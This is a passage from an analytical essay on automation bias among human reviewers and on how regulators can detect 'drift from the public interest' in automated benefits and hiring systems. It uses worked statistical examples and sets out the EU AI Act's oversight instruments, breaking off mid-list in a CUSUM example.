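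Some of the professionals may have noticed the bias and accepted it, because they were paid for picking good performers, not for being fair, and the discriminatory model was the more accurate of the two. The bias would harm rejected applicants either way, and real recruiters have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

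The professionals' own preferences for certain types of applicant also affected their choices, and AI neither strengthened nor weakened that effect. Other studies have found a closer connection between people's existing beliefs and the recommendations they accept. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition.

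Gaudeul and colleagues also cite earlier research on selective reliance. In one experiment, participants evaluating teachers were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

Selective deference is better than blind deference if the reviewer's instincts are good. An experienced officer may reject a recommendation that makes no sense on their own beat. But selective deference doesn't protect people from errors that the software and the reviewer share. Suppose the benefits software wrongly refuses 800 members of a small group. If reviewers overturn 60% of wrong decisions for everyone, 320 of those refusals remain. If reviewers share the assumption behind the refusals and overturn only 20% of them, 640 remain, but the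 overall share of wrong decisions that reviewers overturn will barely fall.

### Reviewing language models

A language model can give a fluent argument for its answer, whereas older systems gave only a score. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that confident prose may make automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

Access to a good model doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access apparently lost much of the model's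 advantage by relying on it too little, rather than too much.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial with GPT-4 in which physicians improved modestly. It also cites work suggesting that the benefit is greater when physicians are trained in AI or the model is part of a collaborative workflow.

In a more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate the recommendation was likely to be, based on the average rating from three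 other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial doesn't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light was responsible. A traffic light that depends on other models also fails when those models make the same mistake as the system being checked. Bauer treats this as a general problem with using AI to check AI, because the check is less useful the more both systems rely on the same underlying model. Still, the physicians had already received AI training, so the trial suggests that a warning about a particular case can help beyond general training.

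### Which remedies researchers have tested

Training and warnings help a little. According to Green, training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but can't eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the system's output. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. The AI Act's duty to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias therefore relies on one of the weaker remedies.

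Explanations have a disappointing record, though many laws and guidelines call for them. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine when the predictions came with explanations. The study was large for this field, with 572 clinicians assessing nine cases each, according to AuntMinnie. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in recommendations. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors.

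These results concern reviewers. An explanation may be far more useful to a claimant, who can check it against her own payslip.

The EDPS recommends confidence scores for automated systems. Clinicians in the knee study saw colour-coded scores, and the researchers had told them to be careful when confidence was low. They did well overall, but the AI still misled them 132 times. Since everyone in the AI round saw the scores, the study doesn't show how much the scores helped.

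**Judging before seeing the output** has better support. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making their own preliminary decision. The knee study suggests a possible reason, since the clinicians recognised more of the AI's errors when they couldn't see its answer. But reviewers then have to do the whole job on every file, which an agency that bought software to save time may not allow.

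**Withholding doubtful suggestions** requires less work. In the knee study, the AI's suggestions did more harm than good within a band of uncertain results. In a simulation, hiding those suggestions reduced automation bias by 41.7%, assuming that clinicians would give the same answers as when they worked alone. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) explores a similar method, in which a second model identifies predictions that are likely to be wrong and hides them from the clinician. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues were particularly concerned about patient groups for whom a system is less accurate. A benefits agency using this method would send some claims to a caseworker with no recommendation.

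The evidence on three other conditions is much thinner. None of these experiments gave some reviewers independent evidence and denied it to others, although the contrast between the knee study and the ETH students suggests such evidence matters a great deal. They didn't test feedback either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they couldn't judge the AI or themselves without learning how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) sensibly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, but nobody in the study received such data.

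The third condition is workload. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check, which suggests that rushed reviewers will defer more too. But an agency that doubles the time allowed for each file may not get better reviews, because reviewers may not use the extra time. Clinicians in the knee study averaged 14 seconds per scan without AI and 9.4 seconds with it, and the non-specialists cut their time almost in half.

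### From laboratory tasks to real caseloads

Laboratory studies contain far more errors than most real caseloads. The mammography suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, and half of the cases in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial contained planted errors. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of healthy women and women with cancer to study how radiologists are affected by a mix with far more cancers than ordinary screening. A benefits reviewer who has just approved 50 correct decisions in a row may check the next one less carefully, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors at work than in an experiment. But reviewers who expect few errors may also raise fewer false alarms.

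Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the errors software actually makes, which often occur in cases that are difficult for people too. The source that describes the X-ray research also mentions a pathology experiment in which AI improved results overall but misled people on hard cases. The knee study is more realistic in this respect than the mammography study, because its errors came from a working system.

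Professional reviewers have some advantages over people in experiments. They can phone a claimant or ask a colleague, and someone will suffer if they get it wrong. But they may also have quotas, managers who dislike overrides, and a queue of several hundred files. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per denial, and no experiment described here tried to reproduce those conditions.

Field studies avoid these problems but usually can't establish which decisions were right. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some physicians received material from a chatbot before the consultation. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which physicians had received the material, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they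 would have caught its errors, because the comparison did not depend on the chatbot being wrong.

The studies differ too much for anyone to predict from them how reviewers at a particular agency will perform. If the benefits agency's reviewers had the same rates as the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study, its 5,000 errors would grow to about 19,500, but with the rates from the knee study they would fall to about 2,300. To find out which result is closer to its own, the agency would have to measure its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates, using files for which it already knows the right answer.

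## What drift from the public interest means

Drift from the public interest is a growing gap between what a system does and the public purpose that justified using it. That purpose is the standard for judging the system as a whole. Checking whether a reviewer caught an error in a single claim requires a right answer to compare with, which can usually be found in the law.

Regulators already have to apply standards of this kind. *Article 82* of the AI Act (European Commission) covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still threaten health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". The national authority must make the operator remove the risk, but the article doesn't define those other aspects. Boot (2024), in *The Public Interest*, finds that the term is also left undefined in other areas of law, from data protection to expropriation. Some legal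 scholars worry that judges rely on their own ideas of what it means.

### Three theories of the public interest

Bitonti's *Where it all starts* distinguishes five conceptions of the public interest, and Rodney Scott's *Pursuing the public interest* (2020), an article in Public Sector for New Zealand's public servants, has six. Three of the ideas behind these conceptions would each lead a regulator to measure something different.

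On the first theory, a policy is in the public interest if it benefits people *on balance*, counting everyone's gains and losses equally. But it is hard to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and *An old debate renewed* (Galston, 2007) recounts how many economists gave up trying. Some looked instead for policies that help some people and harm no one, but hardly any public measure does this. Others accepted a policy if the winners could afford to compensate the losers, even if they never did, which can leave the losers worse off. Both tests also assume that the starting point is fair. The philosopher Virginia Held objected that if the starting point is very unjust, the public interest may require some people to lose.

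The second theory is based on interests that everyone shares. Brian Barry defined the public interest in 1965 as the interests people have in common as members of the public. *The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973) uses the analogy that a policy is in farmers' interests if it is in the interest of each farmer *as a farmer*, whatever else that person wants. Someone who habitually cheats on benefits loses on balance from accurate checks, but as a member of the public still shares an interest in a fund that pays the right people. *The common good*, a chapter in a book of essays for Barry, also argues that the phrase can't plausibly mean people's net interests. Held thought excluding net interests was a weakness, because people would actually appeal to them when asserting their interests.

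On the third theory, the public interest is whatever people decide through a fair public procedure, such as a vote or a consultation. Galston replies that people disagree about which procedures are fair for much the same reasons they disagree about policy. Blum, in *Determining the Common Good*, adds that a purely procedural theory can't explain how a democratic decision could authorise something that damages the common good. Blum would keep the procedure but set substantive limits on its outcomes.

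Suppose the invented benefits agency can update its software so that it makes 250 fewer wrong decisions a year for most claimants but 50 more for the small group of 2,000. Total errors would fall from 5,000 to 4,800. A regulator who adds up benefits and harms would approve, unless the group's errors were much more harmful than other claimants' errors. One who looks for shared interests would ask what any claimant needs, regardless of group, and would object that the group's error rate had risen to 7.5% while everyone else's had fallen to 4.7%. A regulator who relies on procedure would ask who approved the trade-off and whether anyone from the group had a say.

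### The purpose of the statute

In practice, regulators seldom choose between these theories and instead use the purpose of the law they enforce. In *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes and is not a general licence to promote public welfare. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had asked the Federal Power Commission to ban job discrimination by the energy companies it regulated. The court accepted that ending discrimination was an important national goal, but Congress had told the commission to promote plentiful energy at reasonable prices. The commission could therefore stop companies from passing the cost of illegal discrimination on to customers but could not ban the discrimination itself.

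The court contrasted this with broadcasting, where the regulator could make rules about employment because it had to ensure programmes reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minorities. The phrase "public interest" can therefore give two regulators quite different duties.

Scotland has put the purposes of its benefits system into law. *Tenets and Oversight*, the first part of the Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018, lists eight principles, including respect for dignity, reducing poverty, and efficiency and value for money. Courts may take them into account, but breaching them is not in itself a ground for legal action. The Act also requires ministers to publish their best estimate of how far eligible people are receiving help. This estimate is a useful benchmark for drift because it includes people who never applied or gave up, whom an agency's error rate leaves out.

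A statute's purposes can conflict. The Scottish Government's *Social security principles and a rights based approach* acknowledged concern that value for money might conflict with the other principles. A regulator given only a list of principles must decide how much dignity to give up for a given saving, or ask the legislature to decide.

### Changes in the data and in what they mean

People use "drift" for at least five problems. Two come from statistics, where X is the data a system receives and Y is the outcome it should predict or decide.

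In the first, called *covariate shift*, the mix of incoming data, P(X), changes, but the relation between data and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose the agency's software gets 4% of claims wrong when the claimant has a regular wage and 14% when income is irregular. If a tenth of claimants have irregular incomes, the overall error rate is 5%. If more people take up casual work and that share grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to 7%, or 7,000 wrong decisions a year, even though the software is as accurate as before for each group.

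In the second, called *concept drift*, P(Y|X) changes, so the same data come to mean something different. Suppose the software treats two adults at one address as a couple and adds their incomes together. The agency receives 10,000 such claims a year, and when it wrote the rule, 90% came from couples. Then rents go up and more strangers share flats. The agency still receives 10,000 claims, but only 70% now come from couples, so the rule is wrong about 3,000 claims a year instead of 1,000.

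*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an agency can detect a change in incoming data from the data alone, but it needs to know the outcomes to detect concept drift. Here, someone would have to find out who was actually living with whom. Gradual changes can also stay below the alarm threshold for a long time.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) recommends retraining a model after concept drift, but reweighting the existing data or collecting more after a change in inputs. Retraining after a change in inputs wastes cases with known outcomes and can make the model's probabilities less reliable. For a program of fixed rules, the equivalent of retraining is rewriting the rule about shared addresses.

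The kinds of cases a system receives and the reliability of its flags often change together. Suppose a fraud detector flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 2% of honest ones, and fraud falls from 2% to 1% of the agency's 100,000 claims. Correct flags drop from 1,600 to 800, while wrong ones stay at almost 2,000. The agency receives fewer suspicious-looking claims, and each flag is weaker evidence of fraud than before.

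### Goodhart's law

The third kind of drift occurs when a proxy measure becomes a worse guide to the goal it stands for. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The more familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the agency wants to pay eligible people promptly and judges its offices by the share of claims they close within ten days. At first, staff work faster and claimants get their money sooner. Then the agency brings in its ten-day rule for missing documents. That share rises again, but fewer eligible people get paid.

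*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified behind Goodhart's law. All four could operate at the agency:

- *Regressional*: The measure and the goal are only loosely connected, so some of the offices with the best figures simply received easy claims.
- *Extremal*: The connection breaks down at extremes. Closing a claim in ten days instead of thirty helps the claimant, but an office that closes everything in one day can't be reading the documents.
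- *Causal*: Claims closed quickly used to be decided correctly because the files were complete. Closing an incomplete file quickly doesn't make the decision correct.
- *Adversarial*: Somebody games the target, for example by recording difficult claims as withdrawn and telling people to apply again.

Only the last requires anyone to act in bad faith.

How much harm this does depends partly on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the result depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. If an office can raise its closing rate enormously by refusing people but only slightly by working better,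 the highest closing rates will mostly reflect refusals.

A regulator might test for this by checking whether the offices with the best figures also pay people correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats such a correlation as only a first check, because what matters is how the goal itself changes as the measure rises. At the agency, the goal would be the number of eligible people who receive their money on time.

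### New purposes and new expectations

A system can also drift because people start using it for something else. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity. Suppose the agency's software estimates how long each claim will take, so that managers can share out the work. The city's housing office later gets access to the scores and treats a high one as a sign of an unreliable tenant. But claims often take a long time because the person is ill or has several part-time jobs. The agency hasn't changed the software, and the score is still as accurate for planning staff time as it was before.

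Laws can undergo the same change. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) uses the term *conversion* for redirecting a policy towards purposes beyond its original intent. Its example is the Sherman Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts but corporations persuaded courts to apply against labour unions. The AI Act gives regulators some protection against new uses. Its definition of "substantial modification" includes unplanned changes that alter the purpose for which a system was assessed (*Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

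In the fifth kind of drift, the system stays the same while the public comes to want something different. Van de Poel, in *Understanding value change*, points out that values can change after engineers have designed a technology around them. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, give the example of car safety, which used to mean mainly protecting the people in the car but has gradually come to include pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, people might accept the agency's software reading every line of a claimant's bank statements when fraud is their main concern, but ten years later most of them might find it intolerably intrusive.

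This last kind of drift is hard for a regulator to act on. Public opinion can shift without any change in the law, and a regulator that enforced the new opinion would be doing the legislature's job. It seems reasonable for the regulator to report that the system no longer matches what people expect, but it would need a legal basis, such as privacy law, to order the agency to stop reading bank statements.

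Political scientists use *policy drift* in a slightly different sense. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define it as a change in a policy's effects that occurs because nobody updates its rules as circumstances change. Suppose the agency's income limit stays at €1,400 a month while prices rise by 30%. The limit is then worth about €1,077 at the original prices, and some people who are as poor as earlier claimants no longer qualify. The software still applies the limit correctly, so its error rate stays the same.

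In the statistical terms above, the relation between income and need has changed, while the legal entitlement at each income has stayed the same. A regulator will see the problem by measuring poverty, but not by measuring only legal errors. Galvin and Hacker add that people who benefit from an outdated rule may deliberately block updates, because doing nothing attracts less attention than a repeal.

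### What does not count as drift

A system that was wrong from the start has not drifted. If the agency's software has treated back payments as wages since its first day, the gap between what it does and its purpose may be large, but it isn't growing. Regulators often look for change, so they can miss this kind of error. This year's results would look similar to those from the launch because the software has been refusing the same people all along.

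Random error isn't drift either. If each of the 100,000 decisions has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the yearly total will usually fall within about 140 of 5,000, so a year with 5,080 errors is no evidence of a change. A single terrible decision isn't evidence of one either, though the claimant still needs someone to correct it.

The third exclusion is a lawful change of policy. If a newly elected government persuades parliament to lower the income limit from €1,400 to €1,200, refusals will rise, and many people may think the policy cruel. But a system that applies the new limit is still following the public purpose, because parliament has changed that purpose. A regulator who called this drift would be overriding a decision made by an elected parliament. Critics can still argue that the law is against the public interest in the first or second sense, or that it violates constitutional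 rights.

It would be different if a manager lowered the limit in the software without any change in the law. Letting inflation erode the limit falls somewhere in between, because elected politicians are responsible for it but may never have voted on it. A regulator can reasonably report the effect and leave parliament to decide whether it was intended.

### Why reviewing cases one by one misses drift

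Some kinds of drift leave every individual decision correct. A reviewer who checks a refusal based on the outdated income limit will find that the claimant earned too much. One who checks the time estimates will find nothing wrong with them, because the harm happens at the housing office.

Even when drift does produce wrong decisions, one reviewer sees too few of them to notice the drift. Suppose the error rate doubles from 5% to 10% for the small group and stays the same for everyone else. The group's wrong decisions rise from 100 to 200 a year, which raises the agency's total from 5,000 to 5,100 and its overall error rate from 5% to 5.1%. That increase is well within the ordinary variation from year to year.

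A reviewer who handles 4,000 of the agency's files a year sees about 80 from the group, or 40 in six months. At the old error rate, 2 of those 40 decisions would be wrong on average, and at the new rate 4 would be. But 4 or more would turn up quite often without any drift. If errors occur independently, the chance of exactly *k* errors in 40 files is

C(40, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(40 − *k*)

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* files out of 40. This gives 12.9% for no errors, 27.1% for one, 27.8% for two and 18.5% for three. Together these make about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of 4 or more.

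The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. One who catches only 60% of them has less to go on:

| Chance that a reviewer finds 4 or more errors in 40 files | Group's error rate is 5% | Group's error rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches every error | 14% | 58% |
| Reviewer catches 60% of errors | 3% | 22% |

If the perfect reviewers raised the alarm whenever they found 4 errors in a six-month period, three or four of the 25 would raise a false alarm each period. After the error rate had doubled, ten or eleven would still find too few errors to raise the alarm. The less perceptive reviewers would raise fewer false alarms, but nearly four in five would miss the doubling.

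A reviewer misses the change because 40 files don't contain enough information, not because of carelessness, and more training wouldn't solve this. Over the same six months, the agency's reviewers together see about 1,000 of the group's files. If someone added up their findings for that group, a rise from 50 errors to 100 would be unmistakable.

### A fraud detector that recovers more money

Suppose the agency's fraud detector accuses 1,000 people in its first year, of whom 600 have committed fraud and 400 are innocent, and the agency recovers €3 million. In its fourth year, it accuses 3,000 people, of whom 1,000 have committed fraud and 2,000 are innocent, and the agency recovers €5 million. The minister calls this a success. Has the detector drifted from the public interest?

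The rise in the number of wrong accusations doesn't show drift by itself, because the number could rise just from the agency growing. If the agency had tripled in size and 1,200 of the 3,000 accusations were wrong, the error rate would still be 40%. But the share of accusations that are wrong has risen from 40% to 67%, so something other than size has changed. A likely explanation is that managers judged the detector by the money it recovered and kept lowering the level of suspicion needed for an accusation, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

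On the first theory, the answer depends on how much harm a wrong accusation does. Compared with the first year, the agency recovers an extra €2 million and wrongly accuses an extra 1,600 people, so the change is worthwhile only if each wrong accusation does less than €1,250 of harm. That figure seems too low for someone who loses a month's rent while clearing their name, though perhaps not for someone who only has to answer a letter.

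On the second theory, everyone has an interest in protecting public money and in not being falsely accused. The theory doesn't establish how much of one interest to give up for the other, but it counts against a detector that protects public money by steadily accusing people falsely. On the third theory, the central fact is that nobody with the authority to accept 2,000 wrong accusations did so.

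If the detector's official purpose is "to recover money", it has not drifted, and the minister is right. If its purpose is "to recover money from people who obtained it by fraud, without wrongly accusing others", it has drifted further every year. The definition of drift is therefore only as useful as the statement of purpose it relies on. If an agency writes down the benefit it wants but not the harms it must avoid, some of the worst kinds of drift become impossible to detect.

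### Whether the public interest is too contested to measure

Many political scientists in the mid-20th century would have thought it hopeless to define drift from the public interest. Galston quotes Glendon Schubert, who said there was "no public interest theory worthy of the name", and Frank Sorauf, who called the discussion "semantic chaos". Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom suspected that the phrase often meant only whatever policy the speaker favoured. Two philosophers, Wayne Leys and Charner Perry, surveyed 75 lawyers, philosophers and social scientists and found radically different views. By this argument, a regulator who says a system has drifted from the public interest is only expressing dislike of the system. Scott also worries that officials who think their analysis is neutral may be imposing the assumptions of dominant groups.

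The philosopher Richard Flathman replied that people could abandon the concept of the public interest, but would then face the same problems under another name. Galston concedes that the concept can't settle every dispute, but thinks it can rule out many bad options.

A regulator can measure narrower breaches without settling the larger question. People who disagree about how generous benefits should be can still agree that the agency shouldn't refuse someone because its software misread a payslip. A regulator can count those refusals, compare them between groups, estimate how many eligible people go unpaid, and check whether another office is using the scores. Scott advises public servants to separate what they can know from what depends on values, and that advice applies here. An investigation could establish the detector's rate of wrong accusations, but the harm done by each one is partly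 a matter of judgement.

This reply has limits, because someone has to choose which breaches to count, and an agency can learn to do well on those while getting worse in other ways, as Goodhart's law predicts. A regulator can show that the share of accusations that were wrong rose from 40% to 67% without any theory of the public interest. But it still needs a legislature, or someone else with the authority, to set the highest acceptable share, preferably before the agency starts using the detector.

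## How regulators try to detect drift

To notice drift, a regulator has to know what a system should be doing, find out what it is actually doing, and be free to report the difference. In practice it needs five things:

1. A benchmark, meaning a written statement of what the system should achieve, which harms it must avoid and how many errors are acceptable.
2. Outcome data, meaning later information that shows whether decisions were right.
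3. Access to information that the regulated organisation doesn't control.
4. Staff who can analyse that information and who understand how the decisions work.
5. Enough independence to publish an unwelcome finding and act on it.

If any of these is missing, drift can continue unnoticed. Suppose the invented benefits agency's error rate for the small group doubles from 5% to 10%. Even excellent statisticians won't find the change if the agency sends them only its overall error rate. If they do find it, the agency can reply that nobody told it 10% was too high.

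### How far regulators meet the conditions

Regulated companies often write their own benchmarks. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but gives the provider a lot of freedom in choosing the measure. A provider could truthfully declare that its benefits software is 95% accurate overall even if 40% of the decisions about a small group of people were wrong.

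Outcome data tend to be missing for the people a system has turned away. If an agency pays someone who isn't eligible, an auditor may discover it later. If it refuses someone who is eligible and she doesn't appeal, her file looks the same as a correct refusal. An employer likewise never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A regulator usually has to create this information itself by having experienced officials decide a sample of cases again.

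A regulator can fail to get the information it needs even when an organisation is willing to cooperate. *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*, a paper the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote for the Senate in February 2025, reports that many municipalities had only a limited idea of how many algorithms they used. Those municipalities couldn't have given an inspector a complete list. The human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe (2026) wants governments to let independent researchers, journalists and civil society groups see the data AI systems use, so that regulators aren't the only ones checking those systems.

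According to the Dutch paper, fewer than one in ten of the offices that audit local government had investigated algorithms or AI in the previous five years. More than half of the 35 offices considered themselves competent to do so, but many had the resources for only one or two investigations a year, on any subject.

A regulator's independence is hardest to secure when the state runs the system being reviewed. The AI Act requires national authorities to act impartially and requires governments to give them adequate money and staff. But the same government may own the benefits software that a regulator reviews and set that regulator's budget.

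### What each instrument reveals

The AI Act contains most of the instruments that regulators use elsewhere, but few have had a real test because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

A *register* shows that a system exists and what it is for. Under the Act, providers enter high-risk systems in an EU database, and public bodies enter their use of them. The entries cover details such as purpose, inputs and operating logic, but not how often the system is wrong. They also depend on how organisations classify their own systems. Of 700 algorithms in the Dutch government's register, only 25 were listed as high-risk AI systems. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens links this to uncertainty about what counts as AI. In 2026, the state comptroller found that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest report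 listed a record number of tools, but that could mean more tools, more honest reporting or both.

A provider can decide that its system falls outside the EU's high-risk rules because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission proposed that such providers should no longer have to register, but Cooley reports that legislators rejected this and kept a simplified registration. Regulators can therefore at least find these systems and question the provider's judgement.

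An *impact assessment* forecasts the effects of a system. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private deployers must describe whom it will affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it, and then notify the regulator. The regulator can later use the forecast as a benchmark. For example, if an agency wrote that it expected an error rate of at most 5% in every group, the regulator could hold it to that. The agency must update the assessment when circumstances change, but it will know they have changed only if it already monitors the system.

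Logs record what a system did. A regulator can use them to quickly spot a change in the mix of incoming cases (covariate shift), but not a change in what the same data mean (concept drift). The Act's minimum retention period is only six months. A claimant's appeal may take longer, so the agency could lawfully delete the log before anyone learned that the decision was wrong.

*Post-market monitoring* is the duty aimed most directly at drift. A provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as the system is in use. But the company that sells the software decides what to measure, and its customers hold most of the data. The 2026 amendments also gave "small mid-cap" companies more flexibility in how they monitor. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129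 million in assets. Many suppliers of benefits software probably fit this description.

*Incident reports* arrive sooner. A provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died. A breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights counts as serious, so wrongful refusals might qualify. But the deadline doesn't start until somebody recognises an incident, and drift often consists of many errors too small to look like incidents individually. A rise of two wrong refusals a week in the small group would not trigger a report on any particular day.

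*Outside audits* are done by someone other than the provider or deployer, although the audited firm usually pays the auditor and supplies the data. The AI Act lets most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) wants compulsory audits for all risky algorithms, including rule-based programs that don't legally count as AI.

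*Inspections* give a regulator the best access. Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand documents and training data, visit without warning and, if other methods have failed, examine the source code. But an inspection takes months, and the regulator first needs a reason to choose one organisation over hundreds of others.

*Complaints* cost a regulator little and can reveal harms nobody thought to measure. But they come only from people who know a system affected them, suspect a mistake and have the energy to pursue it. They can also be slow. In the Uber case, six years passed between the drivers' complaint and the fine.

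With *test applications*, the regulator submits invented cases to which it already knows the answer. It could file 150 claims with irregular incomes, or send employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This yields outcome data within days and without the organisation's help. EU product safety law already lets authorities obtain samples under a false identity, though it is unclear whether that covers filing a false benefits claim. Invented applicants have no tax records, so a system that checks several databases may reject them for that reason alone.

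| Instrument | What it shows about drift | Who supplies the information | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | That the system exists, and its stated purpose | Provider or deployer | Before use, then only when updated |
| Impact assessment | Expected harms, which can serve as a benchmark | Deployer | Before use |
| Logs | Changes in cases and results, but not errors | The system, through the provider or deployer | Almost at once, if someone asks |
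| Post-market monitoring | Changes in performance, on measures the provider chooses | Provider, with deployers' data | Months |
| Incident reports | Serious harm that somebody has recognised | Mostly the provider | Days or weeks after recognition |
| Outside audit | Performance on the tests that the auditor runs | Auditor, usually with the firm's data | Up to a year, if annual |
| Inspection | Potentially almost everything, for one organisation | Regulator | Months after a suspicion arises |
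| Complaints | Harms that people have noticed | Affected people | Weeks to years |
| Test applications | Errors on invented cases | Regulator | Days or weeks |

In most rows of the table, the information comes from the organisation whose system may have drifted. The regulator controls only inspections and test applications, and for both it needs staff and has to decide where to look.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

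Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind that other companies build into their own products. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, access a model directly to evaluate it, and restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

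These powers help detect drift caused by model updates. If a developer updates a model that fifty benefits agencies use, all fifty may start making different decisions in the same week. Each agency would see only its own results, while the AI Office could test the old and new versions side by side. But evaluating a model won't reveal that rising rents have made an agency's rule about shared addresses unreliable, because the model hasn't changed.

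The 2026 amendments also give the AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider developed the underlying model. The office receives the serious-incident reports for these systems and can inspect their providers remotely or on site. It would supervise the invented agency's software if the supplier had built it on the supplier's own model, but a national authority would supervise it if the supplier had licensed the model from another company. Two agencies with the same problem could therefore report to different regulators, and someone would have to compare the reports to see that they shared it.

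### How many decisions a regulator must check

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the error rate in the agency's small group has risen from 5% to 10%. It draws a random sample of the group's decisions and has experienced officials decide each claim again. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided test at the 5% level), and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise. The standard approximation for the number of decisions it needs is

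n = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 150

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Errors come in whole numbers, so the regulator can't hit both targets exactly. If it raises the alarm at 13 errors among the 150, it has a 3.9% risk of a false alarm and a 75% chance of noticing the rise. If it does so at 12, the figures are 7.4% and 83%.

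At 20 files a day, one official could check the 150 decisions in a week and a half, but only if the regulator can identify the group's files. The group accounts for 2% of the caseload, so a random sample of all decisions would need about 7,500 files to include 150 of the group's. Checking that many would take one official nearly two years.

The drift is even harder to detect from the overall error rate, which would rise only to 5.1%. By the same formula, the regulator would need about 296,000 files to detect that rise reliably, nearly three times the number of decisions the agency makes in a year.

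Knowing who belongs to the group therefore greatly reduces the work, but organisations often lack that information or hesitate to use it. Many employers don't record applicants' race or gender, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The EU's 2026 amendments made it easier to use sensitive data to look for bias when strictly necessary, but Orrick notes that they don't require anyone to look for bias.

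The officials who recheck the files can also be wrong. If they recognise only 60% of the errors, the regulator has to distinguish an observed error rate of 3% from one of 6%, which takes about 260 files. If the regulator tests 20 groups with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. A much stricter limit for each group could bring the total risk back to about 5%, but the regulator would then need about 300 files per group, or 6,000 in all.

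### Checking decisions as they arrive

A single sample shows the error rate only at the time the regulator took it. If the rate rises the following month, the regulator will not know until the next sample. Statisticians developed the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart in the 1950s to solve a similar problem with faulty goods in factories. The chart keeps a running score that rises when errors come faster than expected.

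The regulator could check ten of the small group's decisions every week and keep score like this:

- Each wrong decision adds 13 points.
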